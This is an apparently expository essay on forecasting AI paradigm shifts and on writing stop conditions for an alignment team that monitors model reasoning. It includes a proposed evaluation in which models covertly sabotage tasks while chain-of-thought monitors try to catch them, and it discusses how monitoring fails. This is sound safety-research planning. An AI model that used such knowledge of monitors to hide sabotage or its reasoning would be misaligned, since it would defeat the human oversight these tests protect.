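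The design in the first row has little effect on written reasoning because its updates to *S* are linear. A computer can calculate them for all tokens at once, so they add few of the long hidden chains of dependent steps that would let a model reason without text. The second row is the looped design that reports attributed to Astra. The architecture question gives the monitoring team a false alarm in one case and no alarm in the other two, so the team should ask about monitoring directly.

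### A mathematics medal as a test of two worldviews

In November 2021, alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question that would separate their views of how AI develops. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, and Yudkowsky thought abrupt leaps more likely. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

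The winner would get no money, only "epistemic credit", which Christiano counted in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities each of them gave the outcome. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if there was a gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if there wasn't. By his own probabilities, Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's, by his, was about 0.05 bits. The question could therefore be expected to give very little evidence about which of them to trust.

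Christiano's post describes the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about an unfamiliar field. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions that would bear on their deeper disagreement but found none on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky added that the bet came only after a search through events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe.

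In the post, Christiano takes the unusual step of stating in advance how the answer would change his beliefs. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The changes would be somewhat smaller if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

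The smaller version happened in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that the Olympiad had certified only Google's. Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth, which Christiano's rule would have picked as the hardest. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and Manifold's market on it resolved "yes" that December. Neither man appears to have published revised probabilities since, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promised change of belief took place. By then, a commenter on the original post had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

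The result was also less informative than the headlines suggested. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was far harder than any of those. The contest happened to include almost no problems of intermediate difficulty. Epoch AI did see an improvement in reliability, because the models produced five complete proofs with only one submission per problem.

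The wording also caused problems. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's forecast concerned an AI built before the contest. Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% if labs had been allowed until the end of the year. On Manifold, traders argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano posted detailed rules only in 2025, on the page of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They covered time limits, partial credit and how far to trust a company's own grading. The market had about 2,900 traders and stood at 45% a week before the announcements, so having many traders did little to help predict the result.

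### The growth bet of August 2026

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a more recent wager with careful terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would bring explosive growth. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, odds of 4 to 1, so the bet breaks even if its probability of winning is 20%.

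The terms specify the government data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from recession cannot win the bet. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later define people differently. If the reported growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third official estimate, and later revisions do not reopen the bet. Payments rise with consumer prices. The bet's weak points are that the parties have yet to choose an arbiter and that no money is in escrow, so payment depends on honour and reputation.

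Although the bet has good resolution criteria, it would be nearly useless to a team choosing an alignment agenda. Explosive growth could come from scaled-up language models or from whatever replaces them, and it could fail to occur because of regulation or slow adoption. The Olympiad question was more relevant because it at least concerned what AI systems can do.

Payment is another problem for bets on upheaval. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet on fast growth before the end of the world, Christiano found it unsatisfying that one side might be paid only shortly before the end. People who expect money to matter less if they win will demand better odds, so the odds they accept will understate their confidence.

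### How well forecasters have predicted AI

The best record so far comes from the 2022 tournament that preceded the Forecasting Research Institute's work on cruxes. When the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The 169 participants had underestimated AI progress. On three language-model benchmarks and the Olympiad gold, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

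Across all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. This should concern anyone who plans to rely on forecasters for signs of a new paradigm, because a person can build an excellent record by always predicting that things will continue as they are, and that record is no help when they change. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. Forecasters' short-run accuracy showed no relation to their views on long-run risk.

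A later survey produced more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI analysed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior and expecting fast progress. Their median forecast was almost exact on a set of hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and on open-ended machine-learning tasks. It was too high on a software benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters seem to do best where a well-measured trend already exists, which a new paradigm would by definition lack.

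*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's standing panel, which surveys 339 experts monthly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute does not appear to have asked the panel directly whether a new paradigm will replace the current one. Its closest question, in *Wave 2* (2025), was what share of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each of several cognitive limitations was still serious in the best AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel also gave its views on what would enable or block AGI by 2040.

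The panel's written reasons are more informative about paradigms than its numbers. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. Panelists with low forecasts often argued that language models could not do such work, and several said it would take "entirely new architectures". A year later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem found by some 10,000 AI agents, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). Unless OpenAI used an undisclosed architecture, the panelists who thought a new one was necessary were wrong and should now expect more from the current paradigm.

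When a panel will decide a question, a forecast of how many panellists will choose an outcome can be mistaken for the probability of that outcome. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The survey had asked experts what share of panellists would choose that scenario, and the Institute reworded its report after readers pointed this out. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, and therefore certain that the majority won't.

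### Thin markets, hidden designs and conditional prices

Markets more directly about paradigm change tend to have very few traders. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* had nine traders and gave a 38% chance that a paradigm shift would be needed and a 50% chance of breakthroughs that build on transformers. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* had four traders and gave an 80% chance that the best AI would still be recognisable as a modified 2024 language model at the start of 2027, and 52% for 2030. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a design that lasts until 2027 has about a 65% chance of lasting three more years (0.52/0.80), but with only four traders, that estimate may be one person's opinion.

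Long waits further discourage trading, because a trader who corrects a wrong price in a market that closes in 2030 gets nothing for years. When Manifold opened its Olympiad market in 2022, one early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and said the money would mostly be locked up. Secrecy is harder to fix than long waits. Leading developers no longer publish full descriptions of their models, so the judge of a question about architecture may never learn the true answer. Traders then have to forecast leaks and announcements as well as technology.

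A conditional market cancels all trades if its condition fails, so its price estimates the probability of an outcome given that condition. The market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer is conditional on AGI arriving by 2049, and it stood at 44% in February 2026. A team could use that figure as a rough input for the probability that the current paradigm continues. But the figure covers both early arrival dates, such as 2028, and late ones, such as 2045, when transformers are presumably less likely to be in use.

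What a conditional price can't show is whether the condition causes the outcome. Suppose two markets ask about a serious AI accident by 2030, one on the condition that developers give up readable reasoning and the other on the condition that they keep it. Suppose also that an intense race between labs is as likely as not. In a race, the chance that developers give up readable reasoning is 80% and the chance of an accident is 30%. Without one, the chances are 20% and 10%. Let readable reasoning make no difference at all to accidents. The first market should still price an accident at

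(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 26%,

and the second at 14%. A funder who read the 12-point gap as the benefit of keeping reasoning readable would be paying for nothing. The prices are fine for updating beliefs, because losing readable reasoning really would be a sign of a race. To learn what keeping it would achieve, someone has to run experiments or, where possible, let a lottery decide whether the condition holds.

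### Writing the resolution criteria

Most of the failures above come from terms that seemed clear when written. The best protection is to write down a ruling for each awkward case before opening the question. If two careful people rule differently on a hybrid model, the question isn't ready to open.

A forecasting question should name a replacement for its data source in case the original becomes unavailable. Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?* depends on a single leaderboard, with only an unnamed "another similar ranking" to replace it if it disappears or falls into obscurity. Epoch AI studied forecasters who had been asked how OpenAI would rate the risk of AI persuasion under its own safety framework. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework, so the question could not be answered. Questions about a company's conduct should be written so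 that the company can't void them by changing a document.

Forecasting questions also need a rule for ties, and any bias in that rule towards the status quo should be explicit. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves "yes" if its creator finds the contest too close to call, which is defensible but records a tie between paradigms as no change. The growth bet handles close cases better, because it sets a band around the threshold and specifies a more careful measurement to decide cases inside it. Christiano's rules for the Olympiad also guard against selective reporting, since a lab could not make a hundred attempts and present only the one that won.

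For the team that monitors models' reasoning, a question along these lines would avoid most of the problems:

*By 31 December 2028, will written reasoning have stopped helping monitors to catch sabotage by the flagship models of at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI?*

- An evaluator from outside the team and the three companies acts as judge, with a named substitute. The judge holds a sealed set of tasks and runs it on each company's newest flagship every June and December from June 2027. Each model does the tasks once honestly and once under instructions to carry out a harmful side task unnoticed.
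- Two monitors, built on the same fixed model, review every run. One sees only the actions and the other sees the written reasoning too. The judge sets both to raise an alarm on 1% of honest runs.
- The score is the share of sabotage missed by the first monitor that the second one catches. A model meets the condition if its score is below 20% on at least 200 missed cases.
- With 200 cases, the standard error at the threshold is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 3 points. If a score falls between 17% and 23%, the judge repeats the test on a reserve set of tasks and uses the pooled result.
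- The question resolves "yes" as soon as two companies' models meet the condition in the same round. If that has not happened by the deadline, it resolves "untestable" when models that the judge could not test in the final round might have changed the answer, and "no" otherwise. A model is untestable if its developer withholds the reasoning or if it yields too few missed cases.

Forecasters give a probability to each of the three outcomes. If developers refused access, many questions would be void, and the team would lose the forecast in a case it badly needs to anticipate. An open market on a question this narrow would probably attract about four traders, so the team should recruit a dozen or so forecasters itself, including people who doubt the agenda, and publish their median. The team's stop condition should state what it will do after each answer.

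Under these terms, a looped or hybrid model whose written reasoning still reveals its sabotage counts towards "no", and an ordinary transformer whose written reasoning no longer reflects how it reaches its answers counts towards "yes". The main weakness is that the models sabotage because they are instructed to. A model with a harmful aim of its own might hide it better, so the team should be less reassured by a "no" than alarmed by a "yes".

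## Writing conditions for stopping or switching

A stop condition ties the result of a forecast to a decision about what to work on. Without one, a forecast about monitors can resolve as "yes", "no" or "untestable" and nobody has to change their work. The hard part is deciding how much evidence is enough, because a team that leaves at the first bad sign will keep abandoning useful work, and one that waits for certainty may switch too late to make a difference.

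### The switch point

Let *p* be the probability of continuity. The current agenda is worth *V* if continuity holds and *v* if it fails, which in the earlier notation are *N* + *C* and *N* + *D*. The team's best alternative is worth *u* if continuity holds and *U* if it fails, and moving costs *K*. Staying is then worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*v*, and switching is worth *pu* + (1 − *p*)*U* − *K*. Switching is better when

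(1 − *p*)(*U* − *v*) − *K* > *p*(*V* − *u*).

Solving for *p* gives the switch point, the probability of continuity below which the team should move:

*p* < (*U* − *v* − *K*) / ((*V* − *u*) + (*U* − *v*)).

So the team needs three quantities: what it would lose by leaving if continuity holds (*V* − *u*), what it would lose by staying if continuity fails (*U* − *v*), and the time and resources it would need to switch (*K*). All three concern the future. Statman and Caldwell describe the same principle in finance, where managers should compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping and ignore what they have already spent. *K* therefore includes retraining and the months lost in switching, but not the years the team has already put into its monitors.

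Suppose *V* = 10, *v* = 1, *u* = 2, *U* = 6 and *K* = 1. (These numbers are invented, like the probabilities that follow.) The switch point is 4/13, or about 0.31. The team starts out 70% confident in continuity and then sees a sign that had a 10% chance of appearing under continuity and a 60% chance under departure. Its new probability of continuity is

(0.7 × 0.10) / (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.28,

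so it should switch. If the sign had a 15% chance of appearing under continuity, the result would be 0.37 and the team should stay.

The decision changes if the false-alarm rate is 15% rather than 10%, and no team could know the rate that precisely. Telling the two apart by counting would take well over a hundred comparable periods in which the paradigm held, and the transformer is only nine years old. But the team can calculate how strong a sign it needs. With these values, the sign must be at least 5.25 times as likely if the field is leaving the paradigm as if it is staying. If the team's best guess is between three and eight times, the sign is too weak to trigger an exit by itself.

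Calculating the rule's expected value before any sign appears also helps. A correct alarm gains the team 4 units (*U* − *v* − *K*) and a false one loses 9 (*V* − *u* + *K*). With the 10% sign, correct alarms gain 0.3 × 0.60 × 4 = 0.72 in expectation and false alarms lose 0.7 × 0.10 × 9 = 0.63. The rule therefore gains 0.09 units, on an agenda with an expected value of 7.3. With the 15% sign it loses about 0.22, so the team would do better without a stop condition. False alarms lose this much because continuity was more likely from the start and because leaving wrongly loses more than staying wrongly.

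Switching costs matter about as much as the quality of the sign:

| Switching cost *K* | Switch point | After the 10% sign (0.28) | After the 15% sign (0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | Switch | Switch |
| 1 | 0.31 | Switch | Stay |
| 2 | 0.23 | Stay | Stay |

At *K* = 5 the switch point reaches zero, so no evidence could justify switching. Cutting *K* from 1 to 0 nearly quadruples the value of the 10% sign, from 0.09 to 0.34. A team has more control over *K* than over the quality of the signs it will see. It can lower *K* by building tools that work on more than one kind of model, or by keeping one member up to date with the alternative's methods.

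The losses from switching also explain why people with the same beliefs can reasonably work on different things. Suppose a second team already works on the alternative agenda and would lose as much by switching to monitoring. It should switch only if *p* rises above (*U* − *v* + *K*)/13, or 0.46. If both teams put *p* between 0.31 and 0.46, each should stay on its current agenda.

The formula assumes that there are only two possible futures and that the decision is final. If a much better test is due in three months, a team slightly below its switch point may be better off waiting for it.

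### One sign or several

The simplest stop condition is a tripwire, which pairs one sign with one action. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) comes close to having one. It proposes using models' written reasoning to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz writes that the "entire research agenda presented here hinges on" reasoning models remaining state of the art. If a fundamentally different paradigm replaces them before AI reaches dangerous capability levels, he expects that the approach will become irrelevant and safety efforts will need to pivot.

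Schulz carefully defines what would count. Future systems must process and generate language, they must compute for longer than a single pass through the network, and the computation must leave something that people can read as natural language. Models that reason in vectors still qualify if someone can translate the vectors. The conditions also allow for a better but less readable design to exist, as long as developers choose not to deploy it. Schulz has also set up prediction markets on whether the best systems will be reasoning models, but he doesn't say at what market price he would pivot or which agenda he would pivot to.

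The agenda would fail if any one of Schulz's three properties were lost. A rule that any one sign can trigger needs very reliable signs, because each added sign raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of three independent signs has a 10% chance of appearing even though the current paradigm continues, there is a 27% chance that at least one will appear.

Requiring agreement between signs has the opposite effect. Suppose the team will switch only if at least two of three signs appear, and each sign has a 15% chance of appearing under continuity and a 60% chance under departure, which was too weak to justify switching on one sign alone. If the signs are independent given the state of the paradigm, two or more will appear 6% of the time under continuity and 65% of the time under departure. When they do, the probability of continuity falls from 0.70 to about 0.18. The rule is worth 0.39 units,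 more than four times as much as the best single tripwire above.

But independence is a strong assumption. A developer that hides its models' reasoning from competitors could remove readable text from its public interface, leaving outside monitors with less to work on, without changing how the models think. Two signs would then appear for one commercial reason. If all three always appeared together, the team would be back at 0.37. It should choose signs with different causes, such as a measured fall in monitoring performance and a published change of architecture.

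People can also base a condition for stopping on their own beliefs. Asked on a forum what would persuade him that further AI safety work had low value, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher now at Redwood Research, said he would probably not be doing it if he thought there was less than a 30% chance of AGI within 50 years. He would also stop if Yudkowsky, Christiano, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei all thought that alignment was solved. The 30% threshold is effectively a switch point, and few researchers have published one. But nobody else can tell when Shlegeris's own estimate has crossed it, and he would be making that estimate while doing the job that depends on it.

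Shlegeris's list also included humans losing their comparative advantage at safety research, which he thought would be pretty obvious if it happened. It now looks as though this may happen one part of the job at a time. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents the research questions from three recent machine-learning papers and withheld the answers. In a simulated research community called Station, the agents recovered 63% of the papers' findings on average. But when an author of one of those papers rated 24 proposals from the agents that went beyond its findings, three quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5. A researcher who planned to stop when AI took over the job would need to specify which part it had to take over and how well it had to perform.

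### Review dates

A tripwire won't catch a change that produces no sign, or only a sign that nobody listed. A fixed review date avoids this problem because the team has to reassess its agenda whether or not a tripwire has been triggered.

Dates also suit conditions that depend on something not happening. In a forum discussion of AI forecasts, one participant put a 65% chance on language models having been the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035. Another replied that if language models have not scaled to fully automating AI research by 2030–2032, that would be strong evidence that further progress needs a new paradigm. The second participant chose those dates because they expect that, by then, easily available training data will run out and growth in computing power will slow until manufacturers build new chip factories.

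A deadline with stated reasons is better than a round number because others can move the date if the reasons change. For example, if new factories open early, computing power could keep growing quickly for longer, and the deadline should be later. However, the 2030 to 2032 deadline only commits someone to changing a belief, not to taking any action. The two-year range also makes it easy for someone who has worked on language models for a decade to reach 2030 and wait until 2032.

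Du and Chung tested a stricter arrangement on their AI agents. Station runs in "ticks", and every agent takes one turn per tick. An agent proposes a research direction and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. A supervisor, an AI agent that may not run experiments or publish, refuses almost every request to change direction early, but makes exceptions for problems such as a missing software package. After the 60 ticks, the agent either extends its proposal or submits a new one, with a new commitment. Every 50 ticks it also has to assess its own work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert, and some of these assessments require it to write a policy for when to change direction.

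When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the self-assessments, the share of the paper's eleven findings recovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or from about eight findings to about six. The average project length fell from 67 ticks to 55.5. They ran each version only three times, and because they removed both mechanisms together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

It is also a test of the opposite problem. The agents tended to leave hard questions too soon, and the task in this comparison came from a published paper whose approach was known to work, so persistence was likely to pay. An alignment team's agenda might have no such findings waiting at the end of it. The useful part for human researchers is the renewal rule. Carrying on requires a fresh decision, where in most research groups it is simply what happens if nobody objects. (A grant paid in stages can have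 the same effect.)

If a team reviews its agenda only on a fixed date each year, a sign that could appear at any time will go unreviewed for six months on average. That might be too long if, as Astral Codex Ten predicts, a stall in scaling would give way to a new paradigm within months. A team could combine a twice-yearly review with one or two tripwires that bring the next review forward.

### Graded responses

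A graded condition matches the size of the response to the size of the change. Korbak and colleagues sketch one for AI developers, in addition to the publishing clause quoted earlier. If monitorability degrades during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If a new architecture has no readable reasoning, the developer might consider whether to proceed, and document the decision if it deploys the model. If training directly on the reasoning made a model dramatically better aligned but slightly less monitorable, the developer might accept the loss.

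These distinctions are sensible but weak as commitments. "Dramatically" and "small" are not quantified, and developers only "might" or "should consider" taking each response. Some of this looseness is deliberate. Korbak and colleagues warn that research strategies that aim to preserve monitorability unconditionally may miss better ways to make models safe.

Under the formula, moving fewer people does not by itself reduce the evidence needed. If one researcher in five moves, and the gains, losses and switching cost all shrink to a fifth, the switch point stays at 0.31. A partial move makes sense when it changes the later decision. The first person to move learns what the alternative is like and lowers the switching cost for the others. Sending one person could therefore be a good investment at 0.37, even though a full switch would lose value.

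The response can also depend on what has gone wrong. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The written reasoning may omit the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain the information in a form that neither people nor other models can easily understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. A team can work on translating the text in the second case and build a better monitor in the third. But no monitor can extract useful information from reasoning that adds nothing to what the prompt already reveals. A stop condition for a monitoring agenda should apply to that case, and the team should keep working on the other two.

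### Whether to bind at all

Some people would object that an ideal reasoner doesn't need conditions written in advance. On seeing a sign of a new paradigm, such a reasoner would update correctly, compare the options again and pick the better one. A rule written two years earlier would add nothing if it agreed with that choice and would do harm if it disagreed.

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 supports this view. Good showed that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who is certain to respond to it rationally. In the running example, staying without looking at anything is worth 7.30. If the team sees the 10% sign whenever it appears and is free to choose, the expected value is

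0.25 × 3.88 + 0.75 × 8.56 = 7.39,

where 3.88 is the value of switching after the sign and 8.56 is the value of staying after its absence. A rule that required the team to switch would also give 7.39. So the gain comes from looking, and the promise contributes nothing.

A commitment to switch agendas can do harm when evidence appears that its conditions didn't anticipate. Suppose a team had committed in 2025 to stop working on monitoring models' written reasoning once models could do much more without it. By October 2026, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, such advances were already casting doubt on the future of monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also found that developers may be able to preserve monitorability by explicitly training for it, though it is still unknown whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. A rigid rule would have made the team leave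 the area just as a possible remedy appeared.

Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Most researchers probably have imprecise probabilities about paradigm change. If someone puts the probability of continuity between 0.2 and 0.5, a switch point of 0.31 does not determine whether they should switch, and they can remain in that position for years. A rule agreed in advance would at least settle whether to switch.

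A team can also delay a switch too long without misreading the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes series of choices that serve a person badly even though each choice seems perfectly well suited to the person's concerns. Putting off a switch for one more quarter, to finish a paper or keep a student's thesis on track, may be sensible every time the question comes up. But twelve such delays add up to three years, and the team might never have agreed to a three-year delay at the outset.

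The main reply to the objection is that researchers are not ideal reasoners. They have spent years on an agenda, and their reputations and jobs may depend on it, so they have a motive to read each sign as a false alarm. Tetlock's finding that experts update too little supports this reply. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* disputes part of it, arguing that what looks like sunk-cost bias in individuals often isn't an error and may encourage learning. It argues that the convincing cases are in organisations, where the causes are probably things like competition. If that is right, a lone researcher needs a stop condition less than a lab does, and a lab's stop condition has to change people's incentives as well as their thinking.

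Evidence on whether rules help is mixed. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin in which senior executives had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased towards carrying on. Giving them better information or having them commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own did little to reduce this bias. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but neither method removed the bias completely.

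Sales figures from a product launch arrive faster and are more informative than most signs of a paradigm change. Self-deception should therefore be easier in research, so a stop condition that a team writes, interprets and enforces by itself probably won't do much. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested the use of a new decision-maker in a functioning organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first and later decisions. However, *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that external oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have other adverse effects.

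### A rule that forces a review

A compromise is to have the sign trigger a review, and let the reviewer decide whether to leave the agenda. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) directly compared rules that trigger a review with rules that trigger an exit.

In their first study, 183 people at the University of Hamburg took a general knowledge test. Each chose one of three strategies and justified the choice in writing, a step known to make people cling to a decision. One group then repeated to themselves that if they received disappointing feedback, they would switch strategy. A second group repeated that if this happened, they would think about how things had been going. A third had only a general goal of using the best strategy, and a fourth had no instruction. Everyone later received false feedback that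 they had done poorly on the first half of the test, with their most recent scores either improving or declining.

| Rule | Switched after a recent decline | Switched after a recent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exit ("I'll switch") | 58% | 57% |
| Review ("I'll think about it") | 70% | 35% |
| General goal only | 39% | 36% |
| None | 39% | 32% |

The exit rule made people switch more often regardless of recent performance, while the review rule did so only when performance was declining, as a good stop condition should. With only 22 to 24 people in each cell, the gap between 70% and 58% could easily be chance, and the test of whether recent performance mattered more under the review rule fell just short of statistical significance. Because the strategies had no real effect on scores, the study measured how people respond to evidence, not whether they chose well. In a pilot study, the exit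 rule led more people to switch without making them less satisfied with their original strategy.

The second study found that when people had to decide quickly, those with a review rule said they were less likely to change course than those with an exit rule. Forty-eight people imagined choosing a way to commute and then hearing that they were often late, and rated how likely they were to change on a scale from 1 to 7. With plenty of time, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, 4.5 for exit and 4.6 for review. When people had 5.5 seconds to answer, the exit group's rating rose to 6.7 and the review group's stayed at about 4. Researchers will have longer than 5.5 seconds, but the months after a real change of paradigm are likely to be hectic, and researchers may not carry out a vague plan to think things over.

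The running example shows when a review is worth having. Take the weaker sign, with its 15% false-alarm rate, which lost 0.22 units as an automatic exit. Suppose a reviewer examines each alarm, correctly dismisses two thirds of the false ones and wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real ones. The team now leaves in 5% of cases under continuity and 48% under departure, and the rule gains

0.3 × 0.48 × 4 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 9 ≈ 0.26 units,

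before counting the cost of the reviews. So a sign that is too weak to justify leaving can be good enough to justify a hard look. But suppose the reviewer is a loyal friend of the agenda who dismisses four alarms in five, whether or not they are real. The rule then loses a little value, because the few exits that remain are no better chosen than before. What helps is a reviewer who can tell real alarms from false ones, and strictness is no substitute for that.

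This suggests that the team that monitors written reasoning should base its stop condition on the earlier forecasting question. Someone outside the team should set the 20% threshold and appoint the reviewer, and the team should publish the following before the first round of tests.

- **If the answer is "yes"**, the team stops hiring for the agenda at once, and the reviewer has six weeks to report on what has failed. Unless the report finds that the written reasoning still contains the information a monitor needs, four of the team's six researchers start moving to work on network internals the following month. If the review is late, they move anyway.
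- **If the information is there and monitors are missing it**, the team has until the next round, six months later, to fix the problem. If the models still meet the condition then, the four researchers move without another review.
- **If the answer is "untestable" because developers withheld the reasoning**, the team has three months to obtain access. Without it, the researchers move, since they can't study text they aren't allowed to read.
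- **If the answer is "untestable" because there were too few missed cases**, a monitor that sees only actions is already catching nearly all the sabotage. That is good news about safety and poor news for the agenda, and the reviewer decides whether harder tests would change the picture.
- **If the answer is "no"**, the team may continue, but only by writing a new condition with a new date.

Whether a team leaves its agenda depends mostly on the default, because a reviewer who is busy, undecided or reluctant to upset colleagues will tend to accept it. The team therefore has to agree beforehand that it will leave unless the reviewer decides it should stay.

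## Dividing effort between possible AI paradigms

Hedging means assigning some people to another agenda before a sign of a new paradigm appears, rather than moving them afterwards under a stop condition. Under the switch-point formula, moving one person requires as strong a sign as moving the whole team. That stops being true when returns diminish, because the first person to work on a neglected agenda may achieve much more than the hundredth person on a popular one.

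### The best split

Suppose a share *x* of the effort goes to work that pays off only under continuity, which has probability *p*, and the rest goes to work that pays off only if continuity fails. Suppose also that success matters equally in both cases. If a share *x* achieves *f*(*x*), the whole portfolio is worth

*p* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(1 − *x*).

If returns are linear (*f*(*x*) = *x*), shifting effort towards continuity helps whenever *p* is above one half, so all effort should go to the likelier case.

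If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. Suppose one paradigm has probability *p* and gets a share *x* of the effort, and the other paradigm gets the rest. Under the best split, a little more effort has the same expected value on either paradigm, so *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *p*.

Square-root returns diminish more slowly, since four times the effort achieves twice as much. The same reasoning gives

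*x*/(1 − *x*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

The team in the running example started at *p* = 0.70. Seeing the stronger of its two signs would lower *p* to 0.28, and not seeing it would raise *p* to 0.84.

| Returns | Share on continuity at 0.70 | After the sign (0.28) | If no sign appears (0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Square-root | 84% | 13% | 96% |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 28% | 84% |

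The last column is easy to forget, but a team that expands its hedge when a sign appears should also shrink it if the sign does not appear.

The exact split makes little difference within a wide range. With square-root returns and *p* = 0.70, the best split is worth 0.76 and not hedging is worth 0.70, but any share between 70% and 95% is worth about 0.75 or more. Failing to rebalance loses much more value. If the share stays at 84% after *p* falls to 0.28, the portfolio is worth 0.54, compared with 0.77 for the best split.

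If success would matter more under one paradigm, that paradigm's probability should get more weight. For example, if success mattered twice as much under a new paradigm, the current paradigm's share of effort in the logarithmic split at *p* = 0.70 would fall from 70% to 54%.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly returns diminish as more people work on the same approach to alignment. If progress comes from many small improvements that combine well, returns probably diminish slowly and the field should concentrate its effort. If progress depends on one missing insight, twenty more people using the same approach will mostly duplicate each other's work, and some of them should try something else.

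### One researcher, one team and the whole field

In both curved formulas, the first bit of effort is the most productive. That is usually false for a single researcher, because it can take years to learn an agenda's methods well enough to contribute. Someone who splits their week between two agendas may get less than half the results in each, so most researchers should specialise in one.

The best specialism for a researcher depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose a newcomer is 70% confident in continuity, 95% of the field already works on it, and returns follow the square-root curve. One more person working on continuity adds value in proportion to 0.70/√0.95, or 0.72, while one more person working on the alternative adds 0.30/√0.05, or 1.34. The newcomer should therefore work on the alternative, provided they would be about equally good at both. They should join the majority only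 if they are more than 81% confident in continuity. For someone already established in an agenda, the threshold for switching also has to account for what they would lose by moving.

A team of six is perhaps the smallest that can hedge. With logarithmic returns and *p* = 0.70, the best split would be four people on monitoring written reasoning and two on network internals. If the sign appeared, the split would reverse, so only two people would have to switch agendas, and they would join colleagues who already knew the work. Under the stop condition described earlier, four people would switch because the whole team starts on monitoring.

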